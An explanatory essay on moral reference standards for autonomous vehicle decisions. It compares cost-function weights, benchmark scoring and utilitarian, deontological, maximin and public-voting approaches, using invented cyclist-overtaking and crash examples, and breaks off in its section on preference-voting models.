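# Moral Reference Standards for Autonomous Vehicle Decisions

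## What an autonomous vehicle decides and why it needs a moral standard

An autonomous vehicle, which laws often call an "automated vehicle", does the whole driving task itself, at least on some roads. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis have covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Along the way, the software had to make small decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, whether to wait for a pedestrian who might step out, and how hard to brake with another car close behind. Each decision gives someone a little more safety, time or comfort, and often leaves someone else with less. The moral reference for such a decision is the standard by which it counts as right or wrong.

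Human drivers face the same questions, but they answer by instinct, one situation at a time. The bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that a company has to choose the principles behind an autonomous vehicle's answers in advance, and that every similarly programmed car then follows them. If a fleet passes cyclists a little too closely, that is a policy rather than one driver's bad habit, and people can reasonably ask who adopted it and on what grounds.

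### How the vehicle chooses a path

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a modular pipeline, which divides the work into stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then generates or selects a trajectory, a path through space and time that the vehicle could follow over those seconds, and a controller converts it into steering, acceleration and braking.

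To choose among trajectories, many planners use a cost function, a formula that scores each one so that the planner can take the lowest score. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision among the usual ingredients. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, give a compact example:

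$$J = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{clearance}} + w_4 J_{\text{rules}}$$

The four terms penalise long paths, jerky paths, paths close to obstacles and paths through areas that traffic rules forbid. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set how much each penalty counts. In their simulation, a car came up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. With a large weight on traffic rules, the planner treated the opposite lane much like an obstacle, and the car stayed behind the cyclist, alternately braking and accelerating, until it reached its goal after 35 seconds. In a second run with the same road and cyclist, a supervising program detected at 11.5 seconds that the wait had become too long for the occupant and triggered a new plan. A lower penalty on the forbidden lane let the car overtake, and it reached its goal in 18 seconds.

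Newer systems learn much of this from data. An end-to-end model is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor readings into a trajectory or directly into driving commands. Guan and colleagues report that such models learn from recorded human driving, expert planners with privileged information, rewards in simulation and the preferences of human raters. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's version, in which one component fuses sensor data for fast reactions and a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third component predicts what others will do and generates trajectories. A separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

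### Where the moral choices sit

Setting a weight is a moral choice because it determines how much danger, delay or discomfort particular people will bear, even if the engineer is thinking only of a smooth ride. In bidt's example, a car that moves closer to a cyclist increases both the probability of a collision and the expected injury to that cyclist. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* concludes that it is absurd to place a moral obligation on the car, but sensible to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

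Research benchmarks show how specific these objectives can be. NAVSIM, a widely used one, runs a planner's trajectory through recorded traffic and grades it. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula of its first version:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping clear of imminent collisions, $EP$ for progress along the route and $C$ for comfort. A zero on either of the first two makes the whole score zero, but the terms in the fraction allow compromise, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains. Keeping clear of imminent collisions and making progress carry equal weight, so a comfortable trajectory with full progress and a near-collision gets 7/12, or about 0.58, the same as a comfortable trajectory with no near-collision and no progress. The weights therefore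 set a trade-off between danger and delay that the physics of driving does not dictate.

The pass-or-fail terms contain judgements too. *FlowR2A* (2026) reports that the collision term drops to 0 when the car is at fault in hitting another road user but only to 0.5 when it hits a static object, and that collisions for which the car is not at fault carry no penalty. NAVSIM's second version adds a penalty for driving in the oncoming lane outside intersections. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), less than 2 metres of oncoming travel within one second is not penalised, 2 to 6 metres halves the score, and 6 metres or more reduces it to zero. A car overtaking at 30 km/h covers more than 8 metres in a second, so it would score zero, unless the human driver in the original recording failed on the same point, in which case the evaluator waives the penalty. The designers have in effect adopted the human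 driver's behaviour on that occasion as a moral reference.

Developers still make such choices when a vehicle learns from data, but they make them by selecting the data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla abandoned its hand-built modules partly because, in the words of its AI chief Ashok Elluswamy, "codifying human values was really difficult". According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy says a network picks up human values by training on human driving, for instance when to steer around a puddle by using an empty oncoming lane. That may be true, but human drivers also speed and tailgate, so somebody has to decide which of their trips are worth copying.

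The balance of values remains adjustable in systems that use machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a learned planner that lets engineers shift its emphasis on safety, comfort or speed without retraining it. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model resets a car's cost weights, each a whole number from 0 to 10, to suit a user's request.

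### The values of intelligent mobility and how they collide

Intelligent mobility means transport run with automation and data. Its advocates promise safety, better traffic flow, comfort, lower emissions and wider access, for example for people who cannot hold a driving licence (Open Forum, *Humanising self-driving cars*). How a vehicle should behave also depends on other considerations. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and sorted the answers into thirteen categories. Besides familiar benefits, these include compliance with the law, fairness, courtesy and respect for local customs.

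The whole list is hard to satisfy because its goals can conflict. At a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, slowing down protects a person who may be about to step out but delays everybody behind. One of the experts observed that a vehicle that put zero risk above everything might never move. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) notes that a car that stops at every uncertainty may itself become a hazard. An article for the World Economic Forum (2018) raised the question of how engineers should trade travel efficiency against environmental impact. The answer may vary with the trip. In AIhub's example, punctuality could matter more than saving fuel to a passenger on the way to an important meeting. Lanes reserved for autonomous vehicles would presumably help those vehicles flow, but would shut out people who cannot afford one.

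Road users' interests can conflict even when everyone obeys the law. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, give the example of cyclists who feel intimidated by cars that pass legally but too close for comfort. Cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists are called vulnerable road users because they have no protective shell, and a passing distance that matters little to a car passenger can matter a great deal to them. Because the safest choice for one road user may not be the safest for another, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between considering the risks to different road users.

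Computer scientists treat this as a problem of value alignment, which involves making a machine's behaviour fit human values and deciding which values, and whose, it should follow. AIhub defines value alignment for vehicles as acting consistently with the ethical, legal and social norms of the place where they operate. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't specify what a vehicle's planner should do when those norms conflict.

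### Routine conflicts and crash dilemmas

Most of the examples so far are routine conflicts, in which no option serves everyone's safety, time and legal claims. Public debate has focused more on unavoidable-crash dilemmas, in which every option harms someone and the vehicle's choice determines who is harmed. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes one in which a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane and the car must either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic.

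The model for such cases is the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Consequentialist theories judge an act by its outcomes, so they generally favour steering, since one death is better than five. Deontological theories hold that duties and rights limit what anyone may do, even for a better outcome, so a deontologist may object to steering the tram at a person it would otherwise have missed.

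In a crash dilemma, harm is certain and the vehicle's decision affects only who suffers it. Harm is unlikely in a routine conflict, where the vehicle balances small risks of it with delays and legal duties. Elluswamy calls these routine conflicts "mini-trolley problems", though the phrase blurs this difference. Rakow and colleagues judge that classical dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic, while trade-offs between values are common. Philosophers disagree about how much the rare cases can teach about the common ones, but a moral reference that gave no guidance on the common ones would be of little use to a planner.

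### Four tests for a moral reference

A usable moral reference must produce a verdict, be legitimate in the eyes of the people it affects, be possible to build, and let others check compliance.

To give a verdict when values conflict, a moral standard must single out an option or at least rule some out. The supervising program in the cyclist simulation could detect that waiting no longer suited the occupant, but Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resolve the conflict between the occupant's time and the traffic rule. If a standard detects a conflict without resolving it, whoever sets the weights for the competing values makes the moral decision.

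Legitimacy matters because many of the people at risk, such as nearby cyclists and oncoming drivers, did not choose to be involved, unlike a passenger who chooses to get in. They need a reason to accept the standard, perhaps that they had a say in it or that it gives their safety the same weight as the passenger's. A rule that always put the customer's safety first would make clear what the vehicle should do, but it would not give them such a reason.

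Engineers can implement a moral standard only if it relies on what a car's sensors can detect and its computer can work out in time. This includes distances, speeds and lane markings, but not what a stranger morally deserves. Waymo finds vision-language models good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control, so if a standard requires long deliberation, most of it must be done before the car sets off.

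Finally, a regulator or a court must be able to establish whether a vehicle complied. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out that a model that outputs a single trajectory provides no alternatives to compare it with. Waymo similarly objects to pure end-to-end systems because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. In addition to its validation layer, the company runs a "Critic", a model that reviews driving for safety, legality, smooth progress and comfortable braking. This internal review is useful, but outsiders will want access to the evidence. *Ethics2vec* (2025) instead works backwards from a car's behaviour. For a simulated car with 250 kilometres to cover in four hours, it uses changes in speed to work out how heavily the car weighs an accident against a late arrival. This would be far harder in traffic, where the car's decisions affect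 the risks to many people.

A standard can do well on some of these tests at the expense of others. The rule "never cross a solid line" is easy to implement and check, but it can keep a car close behind a cyclist for half a kilometre, and the cyclist may question who benefits from it.

### The cyclist case

The candidate standards can be compared using one routine conflict. An autonomous car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h on a two-way road with a solid centre line, which vehicles may not cross. The opposite lane looks empty, but the car cannot see far enough ahead to confirm this. It can follow the cyclist, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line and leave a wide gap.

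The figures below are invented for illustration. The risk columns give expected serious injuries per 100,000 passes, meaning the average number if cars met this situation 100,000 times and always took the same option.

| Option | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Delay per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 60 seconds |
| Squeeze past in lane | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Cross the line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 seconds |

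Following carries some risk, assuming that a faster vehicle may hit the car and cyclist from behind. The 60-second delay corresponds to following the cyclist for about 470 metres on a road where the car would otherwise do 50 km/h. Each risk is small for any one person on any one occasion. The highest is the cyclist's risk when the car squeezes past, which is one in 40,000. Across a fleet, both the risks and the delays add up, and always following would add nearly 1,700 hours of waiting over 100,000 passes.

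Crossing the line also breaks the law. Suryana and colleagues put a similar case to their experts, one of whom remarked that British law permits crossing the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h). This cyclist is slightly too fast for that exception to apply.

The table has no column for total injuries because adding up the risks to the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver would let a danger to one person offset a danger to another, and some of the candidate standards don't allow that.

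## The case for using an ethical theory

Programmers choose an autonomous vehicle's responses in advance, so they lack the excuse of a human driver who swerves the wrong way in an emergency. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) points out that the car carries out logic that somebody wrote months or years before the crash. The programmers had time to think, consult colleagues and study accident data, so anyone who gets hurt can fairly ask what principle they followed.

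Developers cannot avoid the question of how a car should behave in a crash by leaving crashes out of its program. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* notes that if nobody writes a rule for crashes, the car's general control software will determine what it does in an unavoidable collision. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, regard failing to prepare the car as an unjustified omission, because it means knowingly giving up control over what happens in traffic.

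An ethical theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. With one as its moral reference, a vehicle would treat similar cases alike and have guidance in situations that no engineer foresaw, and injured people could examine and dispute the reason for its decision. Learning from human drivers does not guarantee any of these benefits. Goodall warns that a driver may push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision, and that software trained on such behaviour would copy what people do in a panic rather than what they believe is right.

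Goodall's main example is a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The car can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for the car alone. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works if the bus corrects its course and causes a severe crash if it doesn't. To compare the options, Goodall proposes a simple formula:

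$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of each outcome and $s(x)$ is its severity. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally. In an invented example where a severe crash counts as 10 and a moderate one as 4, squeezing past beats the head-on collision only if the bus is more than 60% likely to correct. If a severe crash counts as 5 instead, the threshold drops to 20%. Sensors can help estimate how likely the bus is to correct, but not how much worse a severe crash is than a moderate one.

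### Minimising total harm

Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, judges an act by the total well-being it produces. A vehicle's planner can apply this by multiplying each person's probability of a collision by the severity of the likely injury, adding up the results for each trajectory and choosing the trajectory with the lowest total. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes this rule as a term in a planner's cost function, but divides the sum by the number of road users so that the score does not grow with their number.

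The rule is impartial. It counts a cyclist's broken leg the same as a passenger's. People who did not know whether they would be the cyclist or the passenger could expect the least harm under this rule.

Goodall shows that the formula can also produce decisions that many people would find unfair. If the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, the formula sends it towards the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalises the rider who took precautions. Information about age would make matters worse. Goodall quotes figures showing that when two similar cars collide, a driver aged 70 is three times as likely to die as one aged 20, so a car that could recognise faces would steer towards the younger driver.

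A utilitarian can answer the helmet objection. Because a car's software is a policy, riders would learn that wearing a helmet made them more likely to be hit. Some would stop wearing one, and total harm might rise. The best rule for a fleet may therefore be to ignore helmets. This answer does not work for age, because people cannot change their age in response to the policy.

Fault is another difficulty for utilitarianism. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, imagines an automated car waiting in traffic at a pedestrian crossing while a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The automated car could move into the next lane, but the other car might then hit a pedestrian on the crossing. A utilitarian car would stay put and absorb the impact, since whiplash is less bad than a death, and would do so even if the impact paralysed its passenger, who had done nothing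 wrong. American common law generally does not require bystanders to rescue strangers, even at no risk to themselves, so utilitarianism would demand far more of the passenger than the law demands of a bystander.

### Constraints and rights

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses two of Foot's cases to set out the classic argument for deontological limits on causing harm. Most people think that the driver of a runaway tram may steer towards one person to avoid hitting five, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. In both cases one person dies and five live, so something other than the number of deaths must explain why people judge them differently.

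Foot's explanation is that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody either way, and killing one person is better than killing five. The surgeon, however, can either kill one person or let five die. The philosopher Frances Kamm instead proposes a Principle of Permissible Harm, under which killing one person may be justified if the same event saves a larger number, but not if the killing is merely a means of saving them. Turning the tram would save the five even if the other track were empty, whereas pushing a heavy man off a bridge would save them only because his body would stop the tram.

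The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, has a similar condition. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) explains that the doctrine allows an act with a harmful side effect only if the act itself is good or neutral, the harm is foreseen but unintended, the good does not come about through the harm, and there is a proportionate reason for acting.

Keeling applies these ideas to a traffic case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous car can brake, and the crowd will die, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but deflecting the skid. A car that only minimised harm would have to ram the rider. Keeling finds this requirement too demanding and concludes that there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

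Programmers can easily oversimplify such theories. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) represents Kant's ethics as a single instruction never to change course, whoever is in the way. Rules applied literally can also defeat their own purpose. Goodall observes that a ban on harming humans would forbid a car from braking hard to avoid a collision, because hard braking causes whiplash.

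A better translation would treat the constraint as a filter. The planner could simulate each manoeuvre again with one person removed from the scene. If the manoeuvre no longer protects the others, it depends on hitting that person, and the planner discards it. Designers would still have to decide which constraint to use. In an example from Nyholm and Smids, a truck veers towards a car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by mounting the pavement and killing an elderly pedestrian. Foot's account seems to forbid this, because the truck would kill the five but the car would kill the pedestrian. Kamm's seems to permit it, because the escape would work just as well on an empty pavement.

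### Maximin behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed an alternative to both approaches in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It draws on John Rawls, who held that fair rules are those people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) explains that, in a crash, the veil would conceal whether someone was the passenger or a pedestrian. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best.

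Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes the procedure. The car lists the people involved and the actions open to it, then estimates each person's chance of survival under each action. It picks the action whose lowest chance of survival is highest. If two actions tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If every figure ties, it chooses at random.

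In the blog's example, four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes but stays on course, each pedestrian's chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves, so it stays on course and hits the pedestrians. On average about 3.8 people would die, compared with about 1 if it swerved. If these two low figures were swapped, the car would swerve. The number of pedestrians makes no difference, so the verdict would be the same with forty.

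Philosophical Disquisitions reports several of Leben's replies to objections. One objection is that maximin might reward people for failing to protect themselves, since it favours whoever is most likely to die. Leben replies that such crashes are too rare to outweigh the everyday benefits of a seat belt. To the objection about the counterintuitive result, Leben replies that every moral rule produces some counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently, and that somebody who really did not know which role they would have might prefer maximin.

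This last claim is doubtful. Suppose a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being any of the five people in the example. Their chance of surviving is about 24% if the car stays on course and 79% if it swerves. To prefer staying on course, they would have to care far more about the difference between a 5% and a 1% chance in the worst position than about their overall chance of surviving. Extreme caution makes more sense for someone who has no idea how likely each position is, but accident statistics give road users at least a rough idea.

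### One crash, three verdicts

The theories can recommend different actions in a single hypothetical crash. A car with one passenger is going too fast to stop before a crossing, where four pedestrians are spread across the full width of the road. The car can brake in a straight line and hit the pedestrians, steer into a wall, or steer into a motorcyclist waiting beside the car. The impact with the rider and motorcycle would stop the car before the crossing. The table gives each person's probability of death.

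| Option | Each of four pedestrians | Passenger | Motorcyclist | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Steer into the wall | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hit the motorcyclist | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the car minimises total harm, it hits the motorcyclist, with 0.8 expected deaths. A ban on using bystanders rules this out, because the plan works only if the motorcyclist is there. If the car then minimises harm between the other two options, it steers into the wall. Under maximin, the car compares the highest individual risk in each option, which is 0.6 for braking, 0.9 for the wall and 0.8 for the motorcyclist, so it brakes and hits the pedestrians.

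These verdicts differ because the theories disagree about whether the number of people affected matters and whether it matters how a person comes to be in danger, not because of any mistake in the arithmetic. A company that announced its cars would "act ethically" would therefore tell the public very little about what the cars would do.

### The cyclist case under each theory

The theories differ less in the case of the slow cyclist. Following the cyclist carries a total risk of 1 serious injury per 100,000 passes, compared with 2.5 for squeezing past and 3 for crossing the line, so a car that counted only injuries would follow.

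But a utilitarian also has to count the passenger's time. Let $p$ be the number of injuries per 100,000 passes that would be as bad as one second of delay on every pass. The total harm is then $1 + 60p$ for following, 2.5 for squeezing past and $3 + 5p$ for crossing the line. The car follows until $p$ exceeds 0.025 and then squeezes past. It never crosses the line, because that causes more injuries and more delay than squeezing past. At the switching point, one serious injury is as bad as about 1,100 hours of waiting. If an hour is worth $20, this values an injury at about $22,000, which most people would surely consider far too little, so the car should keep following. But if ten people are stuck behind the cyclist, the car switches at a tenth of that value of $p$, or about $220,000 per injury. With a long enough queue, the theory will favor squeezing past.

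Maximin compares the highest individual risk under each option, which is 0.5 for following, 2.5 for squeezing past and 1 for crossing the line. The car therefore follows, and if it has to pass, it crosses the line. The algorithm considers only people's chances of coming to harm, so the car would keep following however long the queue became. Cyclists may find that reassuring, but ignoring delay is strange for a transport system.

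A ban on using people rules out none of the three options, because the car does not need the cyclist in order to get past. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is more helpful, and it favours following. The car itself creates the danger to the cyclist when it squeezes past, whereas the danger in following comes from an inattentive driver behind. But if people had an absolute right not to have any risk imposed on them, no car could ever overtake a bicycle, so the theory needs a threshold of acceptable risk. Goodall acknowledges that nobody has defined one precisely, at least for the risk that a passenger must accept to protect someone else.

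Designers could also combine theories. Goodall cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's observation that radiation guidelines both minimise total exposure and cap the dose for any individual. If a similar rule capped each person's risk at 2 injuries per 100,000 passes, the car could not squeeze past the cyclist. It would follow until $p$ reached about 0.036 and then cross the line, so the cap would protect the cyclist without making everyone wait indefinitely.

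### What trolley cases can teach about traffic

Much of the evidence for and against these theories consists of people's reactions to trolley cases, and several critics doubt that we can learn much about driving from those reactions. Engineers often say that such dilemmas do not arise. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, former Waymo employee David Twohig calls the trolley problem a myth, arguing that an autonomous car should never get into a situation where it cannot prevent an accident.

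That is a sensible design goal, but other road users can put even a perfect car in danger. Goodall gives the example of a car boxed in at a red light as a truck with a distracted driver approaches from behind. The rarity of trolley cases is also a weak reason to ignore them. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case came up once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of one occurring in Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would be about one in sixty, so Waymo's experience could not show that they never happen. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, is sceptical of trolley cases but rejects the argument from rarity for the same reason.

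Himmelreich's own objection is that a trolley case requires both an unavoidable crash and enough control to choose the victim, and these conditions are hard to meet together. A car whose systems have failed may be unable to choose. At low speed the car has time to choose, but the harms are unequal because a pedestrian might die where a passenger would only be injured. At high speed both might die, but the car probably has too little control to choose between them. Davnall (2019) goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, arguing that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given what a car can know and how tyres grip.

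If Davnall is right, designers need only one simple rule for most emergencies. Goodall disagrees about the physics, at least at motorway speeds, where braking and swerving together often work better. In any case, "least risky" is already a moral standard, and a defender of rights or of maximin would ask who bears the remaining risk.

Nyholm and Smids object that trolley cases leave out too much. In a trolley case, one person faces a sudden choice, whereas groups of people program a car in advance and can consider many features of a situation. Trolley cases also leave out who is to blame for the danger. Finally, the outcomes in a trolley case are known, whereas a real car has only probabilities, and Nyholm and Smids consider reasoning about risks a different kind of thinking from reasoning about known facts.

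In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez describe a related criticism by JafariNaimi, who finds the utilitarian framework behind crash experiments too narrow. JafariNaimi recommends drawing on care ethics, which starts from relationships and the needs of particular people, and on the idea that what people know depends on their situation. For instance, a cyclist may know things about close overtaking that injury statistics don't show.

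Keeling replies that a simplified case can be informative even if it never occurs. No real gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law describes real gases well enough to be useful. Similarly, a trolley case holds everything else fixed to show whether one feature, such as the difference between killing and letting die, matters morally. If it does, it still matters when blame and other considerations are present, so those considerations show only that trolley cases cannot provide the whole answer.

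On uncertainty, Keeling uses the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car does not know which of several possible situations $\omega_i$ it is in: perhaps the pedestrian will step out, perhaps not. It should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where $cr(\omega_i)$ is its degree of confidence in each situation and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what would happen there if it took that action. Sensors and statistics supply the first term, but somebody has to settle what counts as valuable before the car can calculate an expected value. Keeling argues that trolley cases help with that.

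The reply works well for harm, which the car can multiply by a probability, but less well for rights. People's reactions to certain death do not settle which risks it is wrong to impose. Someone may be sure that it is wrong to kill one person to save five and still not know whether it is wrong to expose a cyclist to a one in 40,000 chance of serious injury to save a minute.

Choosing a policy for a whole fleet looks much more like a trolley case than any single overtaking manoeuvre does. If autonomous cars came up behind slow cyclists ten million times, then on the figures used here, always following would lead to about 50 serious injuries to cyclists and 50 to passengers, while always squeezing past would lead to about 250, all to cyclists. Nobody can name the victims in advance, but whoever sets the policy can predict roughly how many there will be and in which group. *Trolleys, crashes,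 and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports that even some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, a huge online survey of crash dilemmas, see these statistical problems as the ones that need solving.

Keeling concedes that a car cannot run an algorithm like Leben's in a real emergency, because it may not know how many people are involved, let alone each person's chance of survival. Such algorithms also assume that the car follows explicit rules, while many modern systems learn their behaviour from data. Keeling therefore separates the standard that makes an action right from the method for choosing it. A utilitarian may think that people should act on gratitude and kindness rather than calculate, if that leads to better results. Likewise, engineers can use a theory to judge a design without programming it into the car. That is enough for a moral reference,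 but somebody must check from the outside whether the car's behaviour meets that standard.

### Why dilemmas make poor benchmarks

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that it is a category mistake to test the software by scoring its answers to a set of moral dilemmas. In machine learning, a benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of performance. A test of image recognition makes sense because each picture has a correct label, but philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution. They use dilemmas to find out which details of a story affect people's reactions when changed, and then look for a principle that would explain the effect.

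A dilemma comes with no correct answer, so researchers use the answer that most people gave. The score then measures how closely the software agrees with those people, which is a sociological fact rather than a moral one. LaCroix worries that people will overlook this distinction as such tests become standard, particularly since companies do most AI research and would like to call their products ethical.

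An ethical theory could supply the missing answers. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas would be a valid test if we knew that, say, utilitarianism was correct, but we do not know which theory is correct. A car that chose the motorcyclist in the invented crash would pass a utilitarian test and fail the other two. A regulator who had already adopted a standard could still use such a test to check whether a car met it, but the test could not help anyone decide which standard to adopt.

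### Morality or politics

Some critics think this disagreement shows that designers are asking the wrong kind of question. Himmelreich argues that trolley cases are about what an individual should do, whereas the behaviour of autonomous vehicles is a matter for a whole society whose members disagree about morality. Himmelreich's *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, written for general readers, concludes that a city or society has to agree on the answers, for everything from individual crosswalks to the design of the traffic system.

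Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues go further by distinguishing moral questions, about what I should do about other people's interests, from political ones, about what we should do to achieve our shared ends. They consider the regulation of vehicles political, in emergencies as well as in everyday traffic. Even if philosophers discovered the true moral theory, other experts would dispute it, and legislators would still have to deal with the dispute. A parliament could decide, without first choosing between Kant and utilitarianism, to give priority to pedestrians because this saves lives and because nearly everyone walks on some days and rides in a car on others.

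They also think that the law can handle exceptions without moral theory. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. That defence could justify crossing a solid line to avoid a crash, but it would hardly justify doing so to save 55 seconds behind a cyclist when following the cyclist carries the lowest total risk.

Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the rules but denies that acceptance is enough. A society might approve of something immoral, which would be a moral reason to reject its choice. People also don't generally object to laws that rest on moral arguments, such as those against theft and murder.

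The political view is strongest on legitimacy. A company that chose maximin because its philosophers liked it would have no good answer if a pedestrian asked what gave it the right to do so. But Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues judge a policy by how well it serves the community's ends, and a community of motorists might well rank its own speed above the safety of a few cyclists. To explain what is wrong with that, the cyclists would need to appeal to fairness or rights, and the purpose of moral theory is to work out such claims.

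The two approaches can be combined in practice. Goodall proposed that developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists should agree on an open set of rules, starting with widely supported ones: injury is preferable to death, damage to property is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users should be protected first. Where the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should brake and try to avoid a collision. Such rules would keep the car behind the cyclist, or at least stop it squeezing past, without anyone having to settle which theory is true, but they would not determine how long the people in the queue should have to wait.

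## The case for following public judgement

A short set of agreed rules leaves some questions open, such as how long a queue should wait behind a cyclist. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes answering them by asking the public how vehicles should behave and combining the answers. It observes that ethicists have argued about moral principles for centuries without producing a specification that a machine could follow.

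One reason to follow public judgement is that philosophers disagree, so a regulator who adopts one theory overrules everyone who holds another. Philosophers' reactions to cases may also be no more reliable than other people's. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that ethical theories rest partly on the intuitions of a handful of philosophers, whose lives may be unusual and whose reactions shift with the wording of a case. Pooling many people's judgements may cancel out individual mistakes, but it does not correct a prejudice that most people share.

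A second reason is that everyone on the road bears the risk, even those who never chose to. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) reports this point from a workshop participant. Asking every pedestrian for permission is impossible, so giving the public a say in the rules is the closest practical substitute.

Finally, people may refuse to accept vehicles that offend public morality, and a safe vehicle can't save lives if nobody accepts it. This is the weakest of the three reasons, since a company could also deal with public hostility through better advertising.

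Some philosophers find the idea appalling. John Harris, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, calls it "outrageous in the extreme" that survey preferences might decide who dies. How serious this objection is depends on how a vehicle would use the preferences.

### A vote among learned preferences

In the system that Noothigattu and colleagues designed, people first compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Software then uses each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to features such as the number and age of the victims. Next, it averages these weights across people to form a single model, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) explain in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* When a vehicle faces a dilemma, it scores the available options with the averaged weights and chooses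 the one with the highest score.

The model allows for people's inconsistency. If $s(a)$ is the total penalty that a person's weights give to option $a$, the probability that this person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\big(s(b) - s(a)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When two options score the same, the person picks each half the time. When one is a single point better, the person picks it about 84% of the time.

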